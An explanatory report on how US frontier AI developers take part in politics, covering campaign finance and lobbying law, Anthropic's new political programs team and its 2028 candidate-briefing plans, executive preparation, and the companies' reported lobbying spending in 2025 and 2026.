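# How frontier AI companies take part in politics: in-house teams, political giving and influence over AI rules

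## The companies, the rules at stake and the legal forms of political activity

Frontier AI developers train AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. In the United States the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Microsoft also train large models, as does xAI, which Elon Musk founded and has since merged into SpaceX. These companies lobby lawmakers and officials, as large companies in most regulated industries do. Several have also moved into electoral politics, with staff who brief candidates, prepare executives to meet them and manage political giving. Companies pay for some election advertising about AI, while executives and investors pay for some with their own money, and the law treats these sources differently. CNBC, in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending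 on elections* (2026), reported that the two largest AI political networks had raised more than $200 million by the middle of 2026, according to the groups' own totals. Congress was still working on its first national AI law, which probably explains the timing.

### Why the rules matter to the companies

A rule that requires a developer to test a model before release, or to publish how it handles dangerous capabilities, takes staff time and may delay a product in a market where a short lead is valuable. Compliance may add little expense for a company that already runs a large testing team but a lot for a smaller rival, so a developer's support for regulation does not show whose interest the regulation would serve. Liability law also affects companies' costs. When someone uses a model to commit a crime, or is harmed by acting on its bad advice, a legislature can make the developer, the business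 that built a product on the model, or the user liable.

Other rules affect what a developer can build and where it can sell. Data centres need land, permits and very large amounts of electricity, and local governments, utilities and energy regulators have a say over them. Export controls, the federal limits on selling sensitive technology abroad, determine which countries can buy the chips used to train advanced models. A US developer may gain when the controls hold back Chinese competitors, but lose when they stop it from building in a friendly country. The federal government is also a customer, and companies with federal contracts face tighter limits on political giving.

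### State laws or one federal standard

The main policy question of 2025 and 2026 was whether states may regulate AI or whether one federal standard should override their laws, which lawyers call preemption. The industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge, as Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation". Opponents object that Congress has passed nothing to replace state laws, and Ted Lieu, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, described bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing". Republicans in Congress have tried and failed several times to pass preemption. The campaign groups' positions are closer than their advertising might suggest. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours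 light regulation, wants a national framework but denies that it opposes state laws as such. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours stronger safeguards, has fought preemption but would accept it as part of a comprehensive federal law. Much of the dispute is therefore about how strong a federal standard must be before it displaces state law. Democrats take the Senate majority in early 2027, as Greenwood (2026) noted in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, so any preemption bill will then have to pass a chamber they control.

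Three state laws come up repeatedly in this dispute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which state legislators softened before it became law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

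### The legal forms

A company that wants to influence these decisions can use several legal forms of political activity. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and Congress regulates lobbying by requiring disclosure under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, without capping it. The Federal Election Campaign Act, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers, covers election money. The dollar limits below apply to the 2025–2026 federal elections and come from the FEC's *Contribution limits*.

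| Form | Who may fund it | Limit | What it may do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | The company, from its own funds | None | Contact covered public officials to influence legislation, rules or decisions | Above set thresholds, quarterly reports on issues, lobbyists and spending |
| Company PAC | Mainly staff, shareholders and their families, with personal money | $5,000 a year from each person; $5,000 per election to each candidate, or $3,500 for a PAC without "multicandidate" status | Give to candidates, parties and other PACs | Regular FEC reports on its gifts and its larger donors |
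| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and other PACs | None | Spend on elections without giving to candidates or coordinating with them | Regular FEC reports on its spending and its larger donors |
| 501(c)(4) group | Individuals, companies and other groups | None | Advocate on issues and do some election work | Independent expenditures; usually not its full list of donors |
| Independent expenditure | A company, person or group | None | Call for a candidate's election or defeat, without coordination | FEC reports once spending on an election passes $250 |
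| In-kind contribution | Anyone who may lawfully give the campaign money | Counts at its normal price against the donor's limit | Supply a campaign with goods or services | The campaign reports it as it would a gift of money |

### The ban on corporate contributions

The U.S. Code section *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations* bars any corporation from contributing in connection with an election for president, the Senate or the House. An officer or director who consents to such a contribution also breaks the law, as does a candidate who knowingly accepts one. Neither Anthropic nor Meta can therefore give any amount of money to a Senate campaign. For ordinary companies, the ban covers only federal races. State law decides whether and how much they may give in races for governor or a state legislature.

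The statute counts "any services, or anything of value" as a contribution, as well as money, and the FEC's regulations, in the eCFR's *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity*, use the same words. Giving a campaign free use of a model that other customers pay for, or lending it an engineer on company time, would ordinarily break the same rule as writing it a cheque, but a developer may sell the campaign access at the usual price. Under the regulations, a manager may not order subordinates to organise a candidate's fundraiser as part of their job, and the company may not use its customer list to send out the invitations, unless it is paid fair market value in advance.

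The statute still lets a company tell its shareholders, its managers and professional staff, and their families anything it likes about an election, including whom to support. The company may coordinate these messages with a candidate. It may also set up a company PAC.

A company PAC is legally called a separate segregated fund, and it keeps the company's money apart from the money given to candidates. The company may pay the fund's salaries, legal fees and fundraising costs from its treasury, without limit and without reporting them to the FEC, according to the FEC's *Fundraising for a separate segregated fund (SSF)*. Contributions to candidates must come from money that individuals chose to give. The eCFR expressly bars the company from repaying those individuals through a bonus or an expense account. Anyone who asks an employee for a gift must mention the fund's political purpose and the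 right to refuse without reprisal.

A company may ask only some people for these gifts. The FEC's *Solicitable class of corporation* lists stockholders, executive and administrative personnel (including salaried members of recognised professions, such as engineers), and the families of both groups. An AI developer with a largely salaried technical workforce can therefore ask most of its staff at any time, while a retailer or manufacturer could not. It may write to its other employees at home twice a year. Under the FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class*, a custodian must handle the replies and withhold from the company the names of people who gave nothing or only small amounts.

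The limits apply to each election separately, and a primary and a general election count as two. Under the FEC's *Limits on contributions made to candidates by the SSF*, a company PAC with multicandidate status can give a House candidate $5,000 per election, or $10,000 across both. A PAC qualifies for that status once it has been registered for six months, received contributions from more than 50 donors and given to at least five federal candidates. The $5,000 limit does not rise with inflation, while the $3,500 limit for individuals does. These sums are small compared with the cost of a contested congressional race, so a company that wants to spend heavily on an election has to do it another way.

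### Citizens United, SpeechNow and outside spending

Two court decisions in early 2010 opened that route. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, a nonprofit corporation had made a film about Hillary Clinton, then a senator running for president, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from using their general funds for broadcasts that named a federal candidate shortly before an election, or for any message that expressly urged people to elect or defeat one. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down both bans.

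The majority's main argument in *Citizens United* was that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption" (quoted in FEC, 2010). Earlier cases had allowed limits on contributions because a donor can trade a gift for an official favour. The majority also rejected two other grounds for banning independent spending by corporations: that corporate wealth distorts public debate, and that shareholders need protection from paying for politics they dislike. The vote was 5–4 (Campaign Legal Center, *Defending Federal Limits on Corporate Spending in Elections (Citizens United v. FEC)*). Eight of the nine justices upheld the duty to identify who paid for an advertisement and to report the spending (USAFacts, *Citizens United v. FEC definition*). The ruling left the ban on corporate contributions to candidates in place.

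The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* on 26 March 2010. SpeechNow planned to collect donations from individuals and spend them only on independent expenditures, but the law capped each person's gift to such a group at $5,000 a year. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else. They struck down the cap but upheld the duties to register and report (FEC, 2010). The case concerned individual donors, but a note in the eCFR says that, following this case and a related one, *Carey*, corporations may fund these groups too. The FEC has never rewritten the rule, and the U.S. Code still contains the ban on corporate expenditures, so the text of both still appears to prohibit much of today's corporate election spending.

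These rulings led to super PACs. Under the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, a group must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year. It may accept unlimited sums from companies but may not contribute to candidates, whether in cash, in kind or through coordinated advertising. A company may also buy political advertisements itself.

Either way, the law requires the spending to be independent, meaning that it is not made "in concert or cooperation with, or at the request or suggestion of" the candidate, the candidate's campaign or a party. Coordinated advertising can count as an in-kind contribution, which a corporation may not make. This matters for a developer that both talks to campaigns and pays for election advertising. Under the FEC's regulations, if a company coordinates with a candidate in certain ways on its internal election messages, that can count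 as evidence that its later public messages were not independent.

A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, can also take unlimited company money. Tax law lets it do some election work, but not as its main activity. Like an ordinary corporation, it must file with the FEC once its independent expenditures on an election pass $250, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2018). It must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. In the last weeks before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. These filings record the spending more reliably than they identify the people behind it. Public First Action, for example, does not disclose its donors, and the public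 knows of Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it.

### Contractors, parties and an FEC without a quorum

Companies that sell to the federal government face a further restriction. The U.S. Code, in *Contributions by Government contractors*, forbids them to contribute, directly or indirectly, to any party, political committee or candidate. The ban runs from the start of negotiations until the work is complete or the talks end, whichever comes later, so it may rarely lapse for a developer with a steady flow of federal contracts. The Congressional Research Service noted that a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2015, five years after *Citizens United*. On a plain reading, "committee" includes a super PAC, so a developer with federal contracts that funds one takes a legal risk that other corporations do not. The developer can still run a company PAC, and its executives can still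 give their own money, which could be one reason some donations appear in executives' names rather than the company's.

The rules most recently changed on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court, in *NRSC v. FEC*, struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The decision did not change the limits on company PACs or the freedom of corporations to fund outside groups, according to the law firm Covington in *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). It affects AI companies indirectly. An executive may personally give $44,300 a year to a national party committee, and the party can now spend that money on advertising it plans with a candidate. If the executive earmarks the gift for a particular candidate,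 the much lower limit on gifts to candidates applies.

For most of this period the FEC could not enforce any of these rules. It needs four commissioners to approve an enforcement action or issue an advisory opinion, its formal answer to a question about how the law applies. Greenwood reported that it had two on 2 December 2026 and had been unable to hold a meeting for more than a year and a half, including the whole midterm campaign. More than 300 cases were waiting, and nearly a third of them were close to the five-year limit for bringing an action. A Senate committee had just advanced two Republican nominees. Their confirmation would bring the commission to four, so any one member could block enforcement. SpeechNow had the same problem in 2007, when it asked the FEC about its plans, found the agency short of commissioners and went to court. In 2026, an AI company could not have got a formal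 answer from the FEC on whether a free training session for campaign staff counted as an in-kind contribution.

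## In-house political teams and how they differ from lobbying departments

Because the FEC has been unable to answer questions like that one, companies have had to decide for themselves where explaining AI to politicians ends and helping a campaign begins. They do this partly through how they organise their staff. If one team lobbies Congress and another deals with candidates, the company's lawyers can more easily tell which rules apply to a given conversation. Large companies have had lobbying departments for decades. Anthropic has been adding a separate political team alongside its lobbying department, and its job postings since late 2025 show electoral work moving partly out of that department.

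### Who deals with whom

Government relations staff deal with legislators, their aides and agency officials, and plan around bills, hearings and deadlines for comments on proposed rules. Political programs staff deal with candidates, campaigns, parties and employees who may want to donate, and plan around primaries, conventions and general elections. Policy researchers work out which rules the company should support, and policy communications staff explain that position to journalists and the public.

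| Function | Main audience | Timing | Main legal regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government relations | Sitting officials and their staff | Legislative sessions and rulemakings | Lobbying disclosure, gift and ethics rules |
| Political programs | Candidates, campaigns, parties, employees who give | Election cycle | Federal and state campaign finance law |
| Policy research | Colleagues, outside experts, officials | All year | None of its own, but research for a lobbying contact counts as lobbying |
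| Policy communications | Journalists and the public | News cycle | Few limits, until a message urges a vote for or against a candidate |

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee, whatever their job title, counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. Lobbying includes planning, research and background work done for use in a contact. A researcher who writes a memo for a colleague's meeting with a senator may therefore never have to register, but the cost of the memo belongs in the company's reported lobbying spending.

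The division by audience is harder to apply when an incumbent is running for re-election. If an employee gives the same talk on preemption to a senator and to the challenger for that seat, and asks both to support a bill, the talk to the senator is a lobbying contact, even at a campaign event. The talk to the challenger counts only if the challenger already holds a covered federal post, because the act applies to officials and not to candidates. Under campaign finance law, the test for both talks is whether the company gave the campaign something of value.

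Political giving also connects the two systems. Registered lobbyists and the organisations that employ them must report many of their political contributions to Congress twice a year, in addition to any reports the recipients file with the FEC. A company with registered lobbyists therefore cannot keep its election work entirely separate from its lobbying records, even if different people handle elections and lobbying.

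### How Anthropic separated the work

Anthropic started lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, while the state was considering AI safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

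In November 2025 Anthropic was taking applications for a senior lobbying job, described in its posting *Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations*. Most of the duties were conventional, such as running campaigns across Congress, the White House and federal agencies, managing relationships with officials, and breaking policy goals down into quarterly milestones. But the new head would also carry out a "strategic political engagement program", including support for federal candidates whose positions fitted Anthropic's views on AI safety. The person who asked members of Congress for votes would therefore also help decide which members to support. This is legal, and many companies work this way, but it makes it hard to show that support does not depend on votes.

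Over the next three months Anthropic advertised several jobs that sit between lobbying and elections. *Public Policy, Political Research* (2025) describes a job building an in-house polling operation to study policymakers, outside groups and the general public. *Policy Communications Manager* (2026) places policy communications under a dedicated head, who works with the policy and legal teams.

The February 2026 posting, Anthropic's *Policy Campaign Manager*, is for a job running campaigns for policies rather than candidates. The manager would take one issue, such as a bill, and coordinate everything the company does about it, including lobbying, media work, polling, events and coalitions with other groups. The manager would also try to win support for Anthropic's positions inside trade associations, organise replies to formal inquiries from Congress and state attorneys general, and help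 prepare executives for hearings and important meetings. Anthropic called it "not a lobbying or policy development role". That may be a fair description, since the manager might never speak to an official. Under the disclosure act, however, preparing an executive to lobby a senator is still lobbying activity, and the company has to count the cost as a lobbying expense.

Anthropic registered its company PAC, AnthroPAC, on 3 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Twelve days later it advertised a full-time job running the PAC, in *Political Programs Manager* (2026). The manager would handle the PAC's contributions and compliance, support its bipartisan steering committee and advisory board, and manage Anthropic's wider giving, which included corporate contributions, issue spending and work with outside political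 groups. The lobbying department kept a good deal of influence, because the manager would plan contributions with government relations leaders, give them assessments of candidates, and make sure that political spending matched the company's policy priorities.

Anthropic's political work had its own chain of command by 2 October 2026, when the company published the job posting *Political Programs Lead* (2026). The lead reports to a head of Political Programs, Campaigns & Coalitions, who sets political strategy with the company's leadership. The lead would still draw up recommendations on whom to support "in partnership with the government relations teams", but would apply written criteria on AI safety and democratic governance and send the recommendations to the PAC's board and company leaders. The lead would also work with Anthropic's lawyers to maintain the separations that campaign finance,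 lobbying and ethics rules require.

| Posting | Job | Main work | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations | Federal lobbying, plus support for federal candidates | $345,000–$460,000 |
| February 2026 | Policy Campaign Manager | Coordinating work on particular policy issues | $295,000 |
| April 2026 | Political Programs Manager | Running AnthroPAC and other political giving | $230,000 |
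| October 2026 | Political Programs Lead | Building programs for candidates, field work and employees; running political giving | $295,000–$345,000 |

Over these eleven months, the work expanded from federal candidates in the first posting to candidates and causes at every level of government in the last. The stated basis for choosing candidates also changed. In April Anthropic wanted candidates from both parties who fitted its "policy objectives", while in October it referred to written criteria. How much the criteria restrain the team depends on their wording. If a general commitment to AI safety is enough, Anthropic could support a candidate who opposes the company on particular bills. If the criteria include votes on bills that Anthropic favours, its political giving would work much like an extension of its lobbying.

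The separation is uneven because political work also supports lobbying. Under the October posting, political staff gather information on races and committees partly to help government relations staff plan. Anthropic's *External Affairs, US Federal*, an undated posting for a lobbyist to work with House Democrats, lists "political engagement" among the tools for advancing the company's policies, along with communications and third-party groups. Anthropic now has separate staff, managers and legal procedures for lobbying and elections, but both serve the same policy goals.

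### What the political team is meant to do

The October posting covers five kinds of work. The largest is candidate education, in which staff introduce Anthropic to candidates in both parties and brief them and their advisers on AI. This work ranges from local races to a presidential engagement program for 2028. Anthropic promised to do it "on equal terms", a commitment outsiders can check.

Field organising means getting people in priority states and districts to press for a policy. Grassroots organising recruits ordinary constituents, and grasstops organising recruits people a politician is likely to know and listen to, such as a mayor or a prominent local employer. Federal lobbying law does not treat an appeal to the public as a lobbying contact, so a company can do a lot of this work without its staff registering as lobbyists.

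The lead would also manage political giving "as one portfolio", including the employee-funded PAC, voluntary programs for employees, and corporate contributions where the law permits. Anthropic described the PAC as operating federally and in certain states. The law may permit fewer corporate contributions than this suggests, because Anthropic described itself as a federal contractor in standard wording on its application forms for the November and February jobs. If that status applies, a corporate gift to a federal super PAC would carry the legal risk described earlier, and giving to state races and nonprofit groups would be safer.

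Political intelligence is mostly routine tracking of races, committees and possible presidential candidates, so that executives know who may soon hold power. The employee programs offer events and education to staff who choose to take part in politics. Employees may find it hard to treat an employer's invitation as entirely optional, particularly if a manager is keen on the cause, so these programs need some care. Anthropic stressed in both the April and October postings that participation is voluntary.

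A job posting is evidence of what a company intends, but only weak evidence of what it has done. Of these five kinds of work, only giving was clearly under way by October 2026. AnthroPAC existed, and Anthropic had announced its gift to Public First Action. Consistent with this, Anthropic asked the lead to "run the day-to-day" of political giving, but to "build" the candidate, field and intelligence programs and "design" the employee events. It also called the role "foundational" and expected the new lead to do much of the early work alone. The candidate program was therefore probably small or informal then, although Anthropic's executives and lobbyists could have been meeting candidates for some time without a program.

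### The executives in charge

On 4 August 2026, two months before the posting, Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and manages its relations with the US government, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic described the job as leading policy, international engagement and government relationships worldwide. It did not mention elections, so the job as announced is closer to government relations than to political programs.

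Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution, and had worked in three presidential administrations. He also co-led California's working group on frontier AI, whose 2025 report recommended the main measures that SB 53 later required of companies like Anthropic. In January 2026 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, and he left the trust to take the new job. He knows how officials think about the rules, and many of them know him, which makes him useful to the company and is also why such moves worry critics of the "revolving door" between government and industry.

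OpenAI already had an executive with the same title. Chris Lehane was its chief global affairs officer when he spoke to reporters for Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Lehane's background is in campaigns as much as policy. He worked in Bill Clinton's White House, was press secretary for Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign, and later ran policy at Airbnb while the company was fighting city limits on short-term rentals. He brought experience of electoral politics to the top of OpenAI's policy operation, whereas Cuéllar's career was mainly in law, academia and public institutions. The contrast suggests the companies wanted different skills in the post, but it doesn't show how either divides the work among more junior staff.

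Both companies have also recruited directors who served during Trump's first term. Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency under Trump and Joe Biden, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nakasone was a career officer, not a political appointee in the usual sense. Directors like these can advise executives on how an administration works and whom to call, though neither man joined as a lobbyist.

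### The larger companies

Meta, Google and Microsoft built their Washington operations long before chatbots, and each had a company PAC years before Anthropic did. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 88 federal lobbyists and Meta had 86, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had 307 in total, more than one for every two members of Congress. In the second quarter, Alphabet's number rose to 111 while Meta's stayed at 86, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. These totals overstate the size of the in-house teams because they include lobbyists at outside firms, some of whom work for several of the companies.

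The larger companies also lobby on much more than AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's subjects included tax, digital trade and software patents, and Meta's included privacy, encryption and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*. A Meta lobbyist may spend a quarter on children's safety bills and never discuss a frontier model. Comparing headcounts therefore exaggerates Meta's lead over Anthropic in lobbying on AI rules, though a lobbyist who already knows a committee's staff from another issue has an advantage when AI comes up.

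The figures are even less useful for xAI. X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025, reported $190,000 of federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to a list that the advocacy group Tech Oversight took from Issue One. SpaceX, which now owns both, has its own lobbyists and a long history of government contracts. Musk also has direct access to Trump and other senior politicians, which lobbying totals would not include.

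### Federal lobbying spending

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record spending in both of the first two quarters of 2026, but still spent much less than the larger companies. The figures below are Issue One's counts, taken from Tech Oversight's list for the first quarter and Issue One's own report for the second.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
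| Alphabet | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending grew the fastest. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $360,000 and OpenAI spent $560,000, Axios reported. Meta spent $8 million that quarter, according to Axios (2025), or about 22 times as much as Anthropic. By the second quarter of 2026, Meta was spending about three times as much. Anthropic's spending fell from $1.18 million to $1.1 million at the end of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, but it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

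Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). It had spent $5.8 million in the same quarter a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Its total for the first three quarters of 2026 was about $19 million, slightly less than in 2025. The gap between Meta and the AI labs has narrowed because the labs have increased their spending while Meta's has stayed about the same.

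OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That implies they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which would count some money twice if the companies' own reports already included those fees. The increase is probably real, but the $7.5 million is not comparable with the amounts above.

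Estimates for Google differ as well. Axios put its first-quarter spending at $2.9 million, while Issue One put Alphabet's at $4.1 million. The gap is most likely because several Alphabet businesses file separately. Companies may also choose between the lobbying act's definition of spending and a broader one from the tax code, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but a fourfold increase at one company is harder to attribute to differences in reporting.

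Higher lobbying spending does not show which rules a company wants. AI safety standards were among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter, along with export controls and cybersecurity, Axios reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which does not fit Anthropic's filings. But in the first quarter, during a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policies. Some of the increase therefore went towards defending its position as a government supplier, as any contractor might have done.

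The totals also leave out much of the political work. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, but companies also pay for advice that never appears in a filing. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, gets help with its messaging from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate, whose fees stay private because it is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne. In-house political work can also go unreported. The lobbying act's definition does not cover briefing candidates who hold no office or running the company PAC, and a company need not report a PAC's staff costs to the FEC. Anthropic could hire a large political team without most of its payroll appearing in lobbying filings or FEC reports.

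## Candidate briefings and the preparation of executives

Briefing candidates is among the cheapest political work a company can do, and among the hardest for outsiders to see. Company staff explain AI and AI policy to a candidate or the candidate's advisers, sometimes years before the candidate can vote on a bill or sign an order. Anthropic's program for the 2028 presidential race appears to be the most detailed that an AI developer has made public. Nearly all the detail comes from the October 2026 job posting, in which Anthropic listed the stages but did not say what it hoped to gain from each.

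### The 2028 program, stage by stage

The new lead would "map the prospective fields in both parties". A useful map would show who may run, who advises them on technology, what they have promised and where they are undecided, though Anthropic did not say what its map would include. Starting early helps, because a new campaign may have only one or two people covering technology, and they may never have worked on AI. If the candidate wins, some of those advisers will probably join the administration. Anthropic preferred applicants who knew how "early-state and platform processes shape what candidates commit to", so it was evidently thinking about candidates' commitments as well as introductions to them.

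In the summer of 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic contenders for 2028 whether they backed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Only one answered the question directly. About half, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, did not respond.

Four weeks later, several of them had taken positions, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026). Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches" for AI systems. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, called for federal rules requiring third-party oversight. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona planned a bill to make AI companies pay into a fund for workers who lose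 out. These moves followed a series of hacks by AI agents and public warnings from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Musk, which could explain them without any private briefings. But a candidate who has promised independent oversight still has to decide who the overseers are and which models they inspect. A company can probably influence these details in a meeting more easily than it can change the promise.

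The next step after the mapping is what Anthropic calls AI policy education. Some of it is factual, such as what a frontier model can do and how a developer tests one. Anthropic also wants candidates to understand "the case for governing it well", which is a policy position, even if a popular one. The company gains influence over how a candidate frames AI. A candidate who has learned to see AI mainly as a source of dangerous capabilities will tend to look for testing and reporting rules, while one who has learned to see it as a race with China will worry about anything that slows developers down. The company also gains a contact inside the campaign, who may call when AI comes up before a debate.

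Anthropic promised to offer this education "on equal terms" but did not define the phrase. Read strictly, it means that every serious candidate would get the same offer at about the same time, with the same material and equally senior people. A looser reading would let Anthropic send every campaign the same email but send its chief executive to meet only the front-runners. Anthropic also decides who counts as serious, which matters in a primary with fifteen candidates. Outsiders could check the promise if Anthropic published its invitations, meeting dates and slides. The lead's duties include reporting on the programs as part of Anthropic's public disclosure, so some of this may become public, though Anthropic has not said how much.

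The political team would prepare executives to hold some of the conversations with candidates themselves. A candidate is more likely to make time for a chief executive than for a policy analyst, and a chief executive can say on the spot what the company would accept. The company also learns from these meetings which arguments worked.

The lead would also plan for the "platform, convention, and transition periods". A party platform isn't binding, but it can turn a company's preference into a promise that the nominee's staff later feel they should keep. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Conventions are more useful for meeting people, because candidates, governors, members of Congress and large donors spend several days in one city.

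The transition may matter more to a developer than either. Between the election on 7 November 2028 and the inauguration on 20 January 2029, the winner's team will choose appointees and draft the first executive orders. Much federal AI policy rests on executive orders. Trump signed one in December 2025 to curb state AI laws (Moore and Shaw, 2025, *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO*) and another in mid-2026 that asked developers for 30 days' notice of powerful new models, according to Semafor. The next president could revoke both on the first day. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 after a dispute over military uses of its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). A new defence secretary could lift that designation, so Anthropic also has a direct commercial interest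 in who runs the department.

### Candidates for Congress, state and local office

The same employee would build a similar program for other federal races and for state and local ones, again "on equal terms". The House has 435 seats and state legislatures have more than 7,000, so a small team cannot offer every candidate a meeting. Anthropic will have to pick races, so in practice equal terms can only mean treating the rivals in a chosen race alike. A company could do that scrupulously and still spend most of its time in states that are about to vote on AI bills.

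State and local races matter to developers because the winners will vote on AI laws and data centres, and some will later serve in Congress. Many candidates would benefit from briefings on AI. Colvin reported that at a September 2026 rally in a competitive New York House district, the Democratic candidate Cait Conley drew cheers by promising to ban data centres, but nobody directly mentioned AI or its risks.

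Fear may be another reason for the silence. Some people in local races worried about attracting the kind of spending that helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety bill and lost a congressional primary that summer. A first-time candidate who has followed that race may feel pressured by a briefing from an AI company, even if that company had nothing to do with the spending against Bores.

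An executive's public statements can also reach these candidates without a briefing program. In Michigan, the Republican Senate nominee, Mike Rogers, called for a slowdown in AI development after Amodei publicly warned about its dangers. The Democratic nominee, Abdul El-Sayed, had already called for a pause.

### How companies prepare their executives

At Anthropic, the Policy Campaign Manager helps prepare executives for hearings, events and meetings with officials and outside organisations, while the Political Programs Lead prepares them to meet candidates. Anthropic said the campaign manager's work involves coordinated briefing packages. The manager also makes sure the company's Americas team gets positions, talking points, one-page summaries, technical briefings and policy analysis from the company's policy staff. A package for a meeting with a senator would typically explain where the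 senator stands, what the company wants and which questions are likely to come up. For a meeting with a candidate, the lawyers would probably add a list of subjects to avoid, starting with campaign strategy and money.

Executives often need several versions of the same message. In June 2026 Altman was due to meet Sanders, a socialist who wanted the public to take half the equity of the leading AI labs through a national wealth fund. On the same trip he was to see Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leaders in Congress, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Semafor reported that OpenAI was preparing its own policy framework at the time and encouraging key states to pass matching laws that would add up to a national standard. Altman therefore had to discuss public ownership with Sanders and regulation with Johnson without contradicting himself.

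On 17 April 2026, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic was then fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's designation. Anything he conceded could have affected the case, so lawyers probably helped him prepare. On 27 September he had dinner with Trump, who had spent weeks dismissing his calls to slow AI development. It was their first one-on-one meeting, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Goddard's *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (2026). That week Amodei also joined other chief executives at a White House event and signed an accord committing the companies to self-regulation.

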